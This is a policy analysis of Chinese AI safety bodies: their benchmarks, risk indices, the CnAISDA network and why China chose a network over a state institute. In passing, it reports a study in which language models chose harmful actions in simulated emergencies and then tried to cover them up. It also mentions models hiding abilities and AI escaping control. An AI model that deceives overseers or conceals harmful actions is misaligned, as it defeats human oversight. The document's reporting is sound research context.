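The new edition describes defences as well as dangers. In one method, an attacking AI and a defending AI compete repeatedly, which helped the defender repair more vulnerabilities. Another kind of training reduced how far manipulation shifted models' opinions by up to 62%, without damaging their general abilities. British and American institutes do similar research, and developers can use these defences when a test finds a problem.

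The biggest gap is that the lab didn't update its 2025 rating for biology and chemistry. That rating was tentative, and the lab said a firmer conclusion would require detailed study of how an attacker might use the models. The lab was less sure of its ratings here than in any other area, and this is probably where a mistake could kill the most people.

### Beijing-AISI and ForesightSafety Bench

Beijing-AISI, formally the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, works under the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, which has no nationwide authority over AI companies. It is a "new-type research and development institution", a Chinese category of institutes that generally have more freedom over funding and staff than traditional state institutes. The city wants it to connect safety research with self-regulation by companies and to explore new forms of government oversight.

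Beijing-AISI's head, Zeng Yi, is also a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and at Renmin University. Much of the institute's research capacity seems to come from his academic group. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the institute's main set of tests, and 18 of its 21 authors also listed the academy's BrainCog Lab as an affiliation. This overlap gives the institute access to skilled researchers but makes it hard to tell how many people it could assign to urgent testing if the government asked.

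Beijing-AISI says it works on risk monitoring, evaluations, safeguards, ethics and governance. It has published Jailbreak Antidote, a tool for defending against jailbreaks. It also says it is working with partners to build safe foundation models, the general models that developers adapt for particular uses.

Beijing-AISI's closest equivalent to Shanghai AI Lab's reports is ForesightSafety Bench, released in February 2026. According to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), a blog post, the benchmark divides safety into 20 areas and 94 specific risks, and the institute used it to test 22 leading models. Almost all did well on basic content safety, which includes refusing plainly harmful requests. They did much worse on tests of risks from autonomous agents, dangerous scientific knowledge and manipulation of people.

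The contrast matters because Chinese chatbots mainly have to demonstrate basic content safety before launch. If the result is right, a model could comfortably pass the refusal tests in TC260's requirements and still be dangerous once it has tools and a task. A blog of unknown authorship is weak evidence on its own, but CAICT's tests of agents in early 2026 had similar results. Since the two sets of tests come from different organisations, the weakness is probably real.

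Because the benchmark covers 94 risks, a model could get a good overall score because it did well on everyday content, even if it failed severely on one risk, such as by helping with a pathogen. The scores for individual areas are much more useful.

Zeng has also tried to influence how governments use such tests. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work on *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Four of Zeng's colleagues helped to write it. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release if the possible harm is widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to take over from a system, limit its functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down.

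This is close to Shanghai AI Lab's system of lines. The contributors included people from CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, so some of the organisations that would have to carry out such tests took part in the discussion, but the text doesn't represent their positions. It treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most urgent risks. It leaves catastrophic risks to forward-looking assessment because researchers don't yet understand well enough what would trigger them.

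### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, which co-wrote Shanghai AI Lab's framework, also tests models. It calls itself an independent social enterprise and isn't part of the state. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

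The platform gives each model a capability score, for what it could do, and a safety score, for how well it refuses or resists misuse. It uses both scores to produce a risk index. A model is most worrying when it is very capable and has weak safeguards.

Biology shows why it needs both scores. According to the summary *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, four models in Concordia AI's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, beat human experts at finding errors in biological protocols. One of them was o4-mini, which Shanghai AI Lab had also tested, so the lab was right to be cautious about its biology rating. In one refusal test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices. Their safeguards must be a large part of the reason,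 since some of these models were among the most capable.

The index's safety score for an open-weight model describes the original release and may be far too high for altered copies. The model's capability score is probably a better guide to the risk from a determined attacker. Concordia AI found that open and closed models were generally similar in capability and safety, although open ones scored notably lower in biology.

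Between the platform's first report and mid-2026, the news got worse.

| Report | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | Highest risk index up over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control |
| First quarter of 2026 | Safeguards against misuse improving, no progress on loss-of-control safety |
| Version 2.0, July 2026 | Risk indices up severalfold, several models past a key threshold |

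The 2025 figures track the riskiest model released so far, so they cannot fall, and they don't show that the typical model became more dangerous. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier and then safer in three of the four areas. The loss-of-control result also relies partly on honesty tests. A dishonest model may hide its abilities or intentions, but dishonesty is only a warning sign of a loss of control.

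Concordia AI launched version 2.0 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026 and announced the severalfold increase in August. The increase is so much larger than earlier ones that changes to the benchmarks or the formula might explain part of it. It would be stronger evidence if applying the same method to older models showed similar growth. The headline doesn't identify the threshold, which is different from Shanghai AI Lab's red lines. Still, an increase is consistent with the break-in at Hugging Face that July.

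Concordia AI is more independent of the government than the two state-backed bodies, but it has ties to the industry. In November 2026, its staff and employees of Z.ai jointly published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Working with a developer can help Concordia AI write rules that companies will use, but it is also a reason to check the platform's results for Z.ai's models with particular care.

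### Testing models after their release

Shanghai AI Lab differs from the UK AI Security Institute mainly in when it tests models. The UK institute has tested several models before release, while Shanghai AI Lab chose models that were already available. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. They made up 20 of the 31 models on the lab's two lists.

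Access also affects the quality of the tests. A tester who uses a closed model as an ordinary customer tests the model and its filters together, and may not be able to tell which of them stopped an attack. If the developer provides a version without filters, an institute can test how dangerous the model would be if someone got past them.

Both Chinese bodies also have an interest in the models they might need to criticise. Shanghai AI Lab included none of its own models in either list. This avoids having to judge its own work, but it could test those models most easily before release, because it has full access and needs nobody's permission. If it published such a test and delayed a model that crossed a line set in its framework, the framework would become much more credible. Beijing-AISI will also have to decide whether to test its own models and publish the results if its plans for safe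 foundation models succeed.

Neither body has any known power to delay another developer's model. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab put most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion. Its framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for models in that zone, but these were already on the market, and there is no sign that any developer restricted one because of the rating. The British institute can't block a release either, but when it finds a problem before launch, the developer can fix it before the public has access.

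Chinese developers could create a similar opportunity without a new law. In September 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter highlighted Z.ai's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model. A company that lets a small group use a model before publishing its parameters can include outside testers in that group. Shanghai AI Lab's two-week turnaround in February 2026 suggests that testing needn't delay publication for long.

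## How CnAISDA is organised and what it has done

CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab, all members of CnAISDA, test AI models. The network itself doesn't seem to do any testing. It has mainly held meetings since its launch in February 2025.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA's website appeared a few days before the Paris AI Action Summit. An official list of the summit's side events described the network as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina. The network launched on 11 February 2025 at a one-day event run by two of its parts, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Tsinghua I-AIIG's *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) puts the audience at over 150 in the room and 140,000 online.

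The Chinese speakers talked about the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Hu Guodong, who directs an MIIT laboratory for evaluating AI systems, described uses in farming, industry and medicine. Wei Liang, a vice-president of CAICT, covered China's plans for standards and its companies' safety commitments.

In Tsinghua's summary, the most explicit warnings about loss of control came from foreign guests. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, argued that powerful AI systems should have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, and compared this to the rules for medicines and nuclear plants. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, said preventing extreme risks depended on coordination among the countries with the most advanced technology.

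China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the summit as Xi Jinping's special envoy. Tsinghua's list of distinguished attendees at the launch includes neither him nor any minister, so the network started without a public endorsement from a senior official.

### Six proposals

At the launch, CnAISDA shared a document on international cooperation. Singer and colleagues, whose June 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment is still the most detailed account of the network, reproduce it in English and Chinese. It has six proposals:

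1. Build a global framework for AI safety with the United Nations at its centre. AI safety institutes would organise discussions of common risks, and the world would be able to stop dangerous models from spreading.
2. Work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
3. Reach scientific agreement on risks and red lines, and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause catastrophic or existential harm.
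4. Share information about standards, regulation and research among scientists, companies and governments.
5. Set up international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks.
6. Help developing countries to govern AI, for example by building platforms for safety testing.

The third proposal is the closest to the British institute's work, but the Chinese version is weaker because it calls for early warning about such systems and does not mention thresholds. A threshold commits people in advance to a point at which they will react, whereas a warning can come whenever somebody becomes worried. The difference may only be due to loose translation. Five months later Shanghai AI Lab, a member of the network, published its own thresholds in the form of yellow and red lines.

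The first proposal could be awkward for China's AI companies. In the Chinese version, the world should be able to curb both the distribution and the operation of dangerous models. Curbing the distribution of an open-weight model would require someone to decide before release that it is too dangerous to publish.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced the network to an international audience, took a more favourable view of open models. In an opinion piece for the South China Morning Post that February, she accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Transparency is a better defence against ordinary software flaws than against severe risks.

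The proposals are mostly requests to governments and scientists. None gives CnAISDA a specific task or a deadline, so it is hard to judge the network by its founding document.

### Development first in Chinese, safety first in English

The network's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, or "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name, China AI Safety and Development Association, puts "safety" before "development", drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

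Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. This is plausible because balancing development and security is one of Xi's main themes, and a Chinese body devoted to safety alone would have been unusual. Singer and colleagues also think the founders may have chosen the word "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

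But the founders weren't consistent about the English name. Fu wrote "Network" in her opinion piece, and Tsinghua's report on the launch puts "safety" first in one place and "development" first in another. Some of the differences may be due to haste.

The network's Chinese name also predates its launch. Zeng Yi, who heads Beijing-AISI, showed the name on a slide at the United Nations in September 2024, when several groups seemed to be competing for the role. That month, the Internet Archive first captured a website with the same Chinese name. The site listed no people or organisations. It is unclear how the slide or the website is connected to the network launched in Paris.

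### What the eight members bring

CnAISDA has eight founding members, and Tsinghua still listed the same eight in its July 2026 description of the network. The member types below follow Concordia AI's classification.

| Type | Member | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | Tsinghua University | The network's address, its best-known experts and links to policymakers |
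| University or research institute | Peking University | AI researchers, including BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun |
| University or research institute | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research on AI ethics and safety, led by Zeng Yi |
| State-backed laboratory | BAAI | Experience of building models, and a large annual conference |
| State-backed laboratory | Shanghai AI Lab | Tests for severe risks and a framework for managing them |
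| State-backed laboratory | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research on dangerous behaviour by AI agents |
| Government think tank | CAICT | A safety benchmark, standards work and company commitments |
| Government think tank | China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Ties to industry and perhaps administrative support |

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is the least known of the three laboratories. In March 2025, researchers from the institute and Tsinghua published a study in which 12 language models made decisions in simulated emergencies, such as wars and pandemics. Across 14,400 runs, many of the models chose harmful actions without malicious instructions and then tried to cover them up. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. A safety institute might do this kind of work, but the researchers published it under their own institutions' names, not CnAISDA's.

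CCID, a research and service organisation under MIIT, is the most surprising member. It had played only a small part in international discussions of AI. It also coordinates more than twenty organisations, among them the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and provides testing services for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to run the network's administration or to represent the interests of industry among members more concerned with safety. Its military work could make some foreign institutes more cautious about the network.

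Two of the eight members belong to MIIT, but neither the CAC nor TC260 is a member. CnAISDA therefore includes several of China's main testers of AI models but not the regulator that could act on their results. Beijing-AISI isn't a member either, although Zeng is among the leaders listed on CnAISDA's website. He seems to take part through the Institute of Automation, where he is a professor.

### Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying

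Tsinghua University is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there, as are many of its leading figures. Tsinghua trains much of China's technical elite, its academics advise senior officials, and it has long-standing ties to foreign universities. This makes it well suited to host a network that needs access to both the Chinese government and foreign experts.

Three people at Tsinghua have been especially important. Andrew Yao brings scientific authority as China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Tsinghua describes him as dean of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of Artificial Intelligence, and he also leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. At the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, he said humans would certainly be eliminated if they did nothing about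 AI. Xi had publicly praised Yao's scientific work, so officials can't easily dismiss him as an outsider.

Xue Lan, the policy expert, is dean of I-AIIG and an adviser to the State Council. He also chaired an expert committee under the science ministry that published ethical norms in 2021, which called, among other things, for AI to always remain under human control. He chaired CnAISDA's launch in Paris.

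Fu Ying, the diplomat of the three, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. AI Frontiers calls her the network's main public spokesperson, but CnAISDA's website didn't mention her as of June 2025, so foreigners can't be sure whether she speaks for the network, the government or herself.

CnAISDA had no public director at its launch. DigiChina found ten "experts" listed on the network's website with no explanation of what they did. Singer and colleagues thought the leading figures at Tsinghua might form a secretariat if the network created one, but there is no public sign that it has.

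### Representing China abroad

CnAISDA's main purpose is to represent China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Xue said so in Paris, and Tsinghua still described the network this way in July 2026. Its events have brought Chinese and foreign experts together, and its English-only website also suggests it was built for foreigners.

But CnAISDA isn't China's only voice on AI safety. At the next AI summit, held in India in February 2026, the Chinese delegation was smaller than in Paris and made fewer announcements, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026) reports that Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China. Xue's institute took part under its own name. CnAISDA doesn't seem to have held an event there, which is surprising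 for a network that had introduced itself internationally at the previous summit.

In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body, with 28 other countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as part of a push to shape the governance of technology outside the United Nations system. The organisation gives China another way to pursue some of CnAISDA's aims, such as helping developing countries, but it doesn't replace CnAISDA, whose members are research institutions.

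Individual members have other foreign contacts that CnAISDA shouldn't get credit for. Yao, Xue and Fu signed the statement from the July 2025 Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began before CnAISDA existed. The statement warned that advanced AI might deceive people and escape their control.

### Advising the government

Singer and colleagues describe advising the government as one of CnAISDA's roles, and its leaders are well placed to do this. Xue has a position at the State Council, and Zeng sits on a national committee for AI governance. AI Safety in China reported that two other leaders listed on the website, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Wei Kai of CAICT, have since become chair and vice-chair of TC260's AI safety working group. That group gives them more direct influence over Chinese rules than anything CnAISDA is known to do.

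There is much less evidence that CnAISDA, as a body, advises the government. No report or recommendation from the network to a ministry seems to be public. It may advise the government privately, as Chinese experts often do, but outsiders then couldn't separate its influence from that of its members.

The Carnegie study identifies a possible sign of CnAISDA's influence in April 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI. At the session, Xi called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. His call resembles the third proposal from Paris, but the government had already included AI safety in its national emergency plan in late February. That was two weeks after CnAISDA's launch, so work on the plan almost certainly began before the launch.

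Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo in April, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which isn't a CnAISDA member. Three months later, he warned at a conference that humans might be unable to predict or control AI that directs its own training. China's leaders can hear about severe risks from people outside the network, so the April session is weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence.

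### The 2025 safety plenary

CnAISDA has done more to bring people together. On 26 July 2025 it organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC, its first major public activity since Paris. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that this was the conference's first main session explicitly devoted to AI safety. The speakers included Yao, Xue, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the head of CCID.

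In the most notable speech, CAICT president Yu Xiaohui warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAICT's safety report that November still did not cover these weapons.

The most concrete result was a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies had first signed in December 2024. The first five promises stayed the same. The sixth, on frontier safety research, now also committed companies to preventing risks in "frontier fields" and doing more to assess misuse in high-risk situations. The new text didn't define these risks, and it dropped the earlier references to agents and robots. A seventh promise committed companies to taking part in international discussions of AI safety.

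Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE joined the original 17 companies, but AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The two accounts can both be true if DeepSeek stayed on the list because of its 2024 signature but didn't endorse the new version. Its absence would matter more than the five additions, because DeepSeek develops some of China's most capable models, while Honor and Vivo are best known for phones.

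CAICT and the AIIA had prepared the commitments and collected 43 examples, most of them fairly general, of how companies were carrying them out. CnAISDA gave the commitments more prominence and an international audience. This could help if foreign attention makes companies more reluctant to break their promises, though CnAISDA isn't known to check compliance either.

CnAISDA also used the conference to reach a wider public. A notice from the state broadcaster CGTN, *Live* (2025), promoted CnAISDA's forum as a discussion of how to balance rapid innovation with safety oversight. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience at CnAISDA's panels were probably hearing for the first time about ideas such as technical ways to verify international agreements on AI.

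### The closed-door meeting of July 2026

A year later CnAISDA held a smaller and more technical meeting during the same conference. On the evening of 18 July 2026, more than 70 people met in private to discuss frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. They included conference delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, along with science officials from foreign embassies. Three of the four co-hosts were parts of Tsinghua.

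Yao opened the meeting with three groups of risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking as they rely on AI. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), he also presented his university's progress on safety benchmarks and automated testing of frontier models. He argued that countries could build trust through open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat.

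This argument is a good one, but few of the Chinese tests meet his standard, and CAICT's anonymous results clearly don't.

Xue spoke about ways to compare countries' AI capabilities, and Yao's colleague Xu Wei about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab presented a model for judging how mature an organisation's safety work is. TC260's working group had listed this subject among its priorities for standards three months earlier, so foreign participants may have had an early look at a future Chinese standard.

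The participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role AI safety institutes should have. In its account, Tsinghua reported no agreement, joint test or statement, and wrote very little about critical infrastructure, despite the title. A private meeting can still be useful because testers may be more willing to discuss failures when no journalists are present, but outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here.

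On the same day, I-AIIG and two partner organisations held a public forum on AI governance for more than 300 people. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) doesn't list CnAISDA among the organisers. I-AIIG evidently doesn't need CnAISDA to attract an international audience. CnAISDA's name is probably most useful for meetings about the work of AI safety institutes, where foreign participants want a clear Chinese counterpart.

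### No known tests, staff or budget

CnAISDA is not publicly known to have published a safety evaluation under its own name. Its members' tests have already given China considerable expertise, and the network could add to it by having two members test the same model and compare results. As of December 2026, the members do not seem to have run such a joint test with each other or with a foreign institute.

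The lack of resources is probably one reason. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. Earlier, an attendee at the Paris summit had described it in Geopolitechs as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and said it was unlikely to test models in the short term.

Little seems to have changed since then. In October 2025, the Carnegie authors wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese. In its July 2026 account, Tsinghua said the network will "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote safety standards, but it didn't mention any new staff or money. These plans go beyond diplomacy. The members could carry them out without a central office, but they would still need to agree on who does the work and who pays for it.

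Accounts from abroad can make CnAISDA seem stronger than it is. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research group worried about human extinction, calls it "China's own AI safety institute" and dates its founding to June 2025, four months too late. The memo cites the network mainly for its leaders' warnings about AI. These warnings are genuine and show what those scientists believe, but they are not evidence of what the network can do.

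CnAISDA has also published little. Apart from the Paris proposals and the company commitments released at its plenary, no major document in its name seems to be public. Its latest known activity is the July 2026 meeting, but it often meets in private and may have done more since.

### What "government support" might mean

In February 2025 Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support", and Tsinghua used similar words. No official had publicly confirmed this at the time, but the claim was credible because eight institutions under state supervision would be very unlikely to tell an international summit, without permission, that they represented China.

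At the July 2025 plenary, Huo Fupeng confirmed that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Huo directs a centre for innovation at the NDRC, China's economic planning commission. He didn't say which part of the government gave the support, or whether it included money or only approval.

A month before Huo's speech, Singer and colleagues had suggested that the NDRC might be the department responsible for the network. Huo's appearance makes this more likely, since the department responsible for a body often sends someone to speak at its first big event. The NDRC would also suit a network with "development" in its name.

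Other departments had reasons to support it too. MIIT supervises two of the members, and the science ministry funds BAAI and has represented China at AI summits. Xue presented CnAISDA in Paris as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry published in 2023. Several ministries may have agreed to the network without any taking charge, which would help explain why it has official approval but no known budget.

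It is also unknown whether CnAISDA reports to any department, needs officials to approve its statements in advance, or can make agreements on China's behalf. For example, if a foreign institute and CnAISDA agreed on how to test models for dangerous capabilities, CnAISDA's members might adopt the method, but nothing public suggests that the CAC would have to use it.

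## Why China formed a network instead of a single state institute

For much of 2024, China seemed close to setting up a national AI safety institute. It instead formed CnAISDA, a network with no known staff or budget. No Chinese official seems to have publicly explained this choice, so any account of it relies on the order of events, what insiders have told researchers, and a few remarks by the people involved.

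### From a conference panel to Paris

Singer and colleagues, whose study draws on dozens of interviews, found no sign before BAAI's June 2024 conference that China might create an institute. On an AI safety panel there, several Chinese speakers responded enthusiastically to comments by Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who later spoke at CnAISDA's launch. The same month, Zeng Yi announced his "Chinese AI Safety Network".

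New AI safety bodies then opened in both of China's leading AI cities. At a Shanghai forum hosted by Concordia AI on 5 July, a city official said Shanghai was committed to a leading role in AI safety, including the testing of large models (Concordia AI, 2024). Three days later the city set up the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* describes it as a partnership between Shanghai AI Lab's governance researchers and a local centre that tests and certifies information security. Beijing-AISI followed on 3 September, with Zeng as its head and Wei Kai of CAICT as his deputy.

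Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, thought both cities were trying to get their local organizations promoted to the national level. Beijing-AISI had adopted a British-style abbreviation, and in October it hosted the British institute for a meeting. Several websites also claimed to represent a Chinese institute. When the article came out that November, a reader commented that the institute already existed and linked to one of these sites.

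The national government gave only hints. In July the Communist Party adopted the goal of a supervision system for AI safety, which some people took as a sign that an institute was coming. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua, publicly called for one that month. In September, Zeng showed CnAISDA's future Chinese name on his United Nations slide and presented the network as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. So somebody was already promoting a network five months before the launch.

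Then nothing happened in public for months. In November the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco, with ten founding members. China wasn't one of them, though DigiChina reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. CnAISDA's website appeared the following February, just before the Paris summit.

Sheehan has since given a partial account in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, based on what people told him. Foreign contacts had told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation to San Francisco. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one. The bureaucracy debated the idea through late summer and autumn, while different parts of it competed for control of the new body, and eventually settled on an association of existing organisations.

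### Five explanations and what they rest on

Researchers and the available evidence point to five possible reasons for the outcome. They answer different questions, so several can be true at once.

| Explanation | What it could explain | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| The government avoided choosing a winner among rival institutions | The network form | Inference from interviews and from the rival bids of 2024 |
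| Ministries share authority over AI | The network form | Documents on who regulates what, and interviews about the dispute over ownership |
| The CAC already requires safety assessments before release | The lack of a new testing body | Documents on the requirement, but only inference about its effect on the decision |
| Leaders put growth first | The lack of a new testing body | Policy documents, but only inference about their effect on the decision |
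| China wanted a seat in talks abroad | The creation of any body at all, and its timing | The founders' own statements, and interviews |

### Avoiding a winner

By 2024, several Chinese organisations were already doing some of a safety institute's work, and choosing one as the national institute would have offended the others. Singer and colleagues argue that a network let the Party use all of them without favouring one, and decide later who should regulate the most advanced models. In a later article for AI Frontiers, they call the design political pragmatism.

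The rivalry was real, and Elmgren and Guest, two of the three authors, had suggested before the launch that China might form a consortium. They wrote in November 2024 that a Chinese institute would have to balance the interests of several influential groups. Their earlier prediction is better evidence than an explanation devised afterwards, but it doesn't show why officials made the decision.

The argument also has a gap, because a government can avoid choosing among existing institutions by founding a new one and hiring people from all of them. CnAISDA also didn't treat everyone equally. It favoured Tsinghua and left out the new city bodies in Beijing and Shanghai, but Zeng and Wei, the two heads of Beijing-AISI, are among its listed experts, and Shanghai AI Lab, a partner in the Shanghai body, is a member. If the aim was to keep everyone reasonably content, the network seems to have done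 that fairly well.

### Deciding which ministry would own it

A new state institute would normally have to report to a ministry, and it wasn't obvious which one. The CAC had the regulatory powers, MIIT had CAICT's technical staff, and the science ministry advised the leadership on where AI was heading. According to Sheehan, China's leaders also assigned the NDRC to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared, but never announced this. The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, also takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

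The delegations to the first US-China government talks on AI, in May 2024, suggest how many Chinese offices expect a say. China's delegation included people from six: the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's foreign affairs commission. Sheehan believes the American delegation came from three.

People told Sheehan and others that CnAISDA sits under the NDRC, although it isn't formally part of the government. This fits with an NDRC official appearing at the network's 2025 plenary. It would also be a sensible compromise, because MIIT kept CAICT, the CAC kept TC260, and the NDRC got a coalition that took no staff or powers from MIIT or the CAC.

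Divided authority is probably the best explanation for why China formed a network, because both documents and interviews support it. But it can't be the full explanation, because the leadership can evidently settle a dispute between ministries and set up a new agency when it cares enough about the result. In 2023 China created a National Data Administration under the NDRC, which took over some of the CAC's powers over data. Data was meant to drive economic growth, and AI safety apparently didn't have the same priority.

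### The CAC's existing assessments

Britain and the United States had no regulator that approved chatbots before launch, so their new institutes let the government examine advanced models it would not otherwise have seen. China had required safety assessments and a filing with the CAC since August 2023. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year, according to Concordia AI, which compares the process to licensing. Officials could reasonably have doubted that a second testing body would add much.

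In August 2024, a few weeks after the Party adopted its goal of an AI safety supervision system, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, told the state news agency Xinhua that China would develop standards for safety testing and emergency response, and prevent misuse such as leaks of personal information and the spread of false information. Concordia AI's summary of the interview doesn't mention an institute. Regulators often prefer to extend a system they already run, and TC260 published its first AI safety framework less than a month after the interview.

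It is hard to know how much this requirement mattered. The CAC's assessments have mostly dealt with political content, so they were a poor substitute for testing whether models could aid cyberattacks or escape human control. The Party also called for a supervision system almost a year after the assessments became compulsory, which suggests that its leaders didn't consider them sufficient. No known document or interview shows that anyone rejected a national institute because the CAC already had the job. The requirement probably made an institute seem less urgent but wasn't the reason for deciding against one.

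### Growth before new limits

China's leaders had come to worry more about falling behind in AI than about controlling it too little. They had cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, but according to Sheehan, they reconsidered after ChatGPT showed how far ahead the United States was. The generative AI rules of July 2023 reflected this change. Singer and colleagues note that the final rules were less restrictive than the draft and called for equal emphasis on development and safety.

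The law professor Zhang Linghan defended this approach at the July 2024 forum in Shanghai. She called China a "leading follower" whose rules had to foster AI while giving companies reasonable legal responsibilities. Concordia AI observed that the government's main annual report in March 2025 added references to large models and robots but did not address AI safety. Singer and colleagues conclude that a body focused on foreign talks suited a government that did not want to burden its developers with binding safety requirements.

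However, a safety institute doesn't have to limit anyone. The British and American institutes can't block a model, and their governments want growth too. At the same Shanghai forum, Wei Kai of CAICT argued that independent testers provide a public good that can lower companies' safety costs. Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders, made a similar point at Davos in January 2025 when he said that, as in driving, nobody can accelerate with confidence if the brakes don't work.

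Officials could still have worried that an institute would lead to limits. If it publicly found a Chinese model dangerous, the CAC would be under pressure to act. This is a plausible guess about their motives. The excitement over DeepSeek's R1 model can't explain the delay in 2024, because R1 only came out in January 2025, when the bureaucracy had already been arguing about the institute for months.

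### A seat in talks abroad

The diplomatic motive has more direct evidence than any of the others. Xue Lan said at the July 2024 forum that China wanted to be included in global discussions of AI safety, and in Paris he introduced CnAISDA as the counterpart to foreign institutes. Sheehan connects the whole effort to the San Francisco meeting, and Singer and colleagues think the government probably supported it mainly because it wanted to take part internationally.

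This explains the timing well. China usually says the United Nations should lead on AI governance, but it had attended the British and South Korean safety summits and didn't want other countries to form a group without it. But Elmgren and Guest pointed out that China had its own ambitions to lead and might not want to copy a British and American invention. Copying it and then not being invited to join the group would have been even worse. That fear could explain the months of silence.

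Two facts fit this explanation less well. Kenya and Australia were invited to San Francisco without having set up an institute, so having one can't have been a general condition. Perhaps the organisers applied a stricter rule to China, or the foreign contacts gave advice that wasn't official policy. China also didn't need CnAISDA to get into the Paris summit, since Sheehan says China received an early invitation at the level of national leaders. But it lacked a body that could meet with other countries' institutes.

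The wish for a seat in international discussions explains why China created a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, but not why it chose a network. A single institute could have represented China at least as well. Elmgren and Guest argued that foreigners would find one body with an official mandate easier to deal with than several organisations of uncertain influence. Rivalry between institutions and ministries better explains the choice of a network.

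### What the people involved have said

Xue came closest to giving an official reason when he said in Paris that CnAISDA was a way to bring together China's leading resources and expertise in AI development and safety. This is a reasonable argument for a network, because China's experts already had jobs, computers and data at their own institutions, and a new institute would have had to hire them away or duplicate their work. But the members are not yet known to have run a joint test.

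The founders also presented their organisation's form as normal. In the document they shared in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, they note that countries have set up various kinds of AI safety organisation. The English version gives "institutes and associations" as examples, and the Chinese version gives institutes and "safety research networks". In each language, the second example matches the word in CnAISDA's own name. The wording implies that a network is as legitimate as an institute, but it doesn't explain why China preferred a network.

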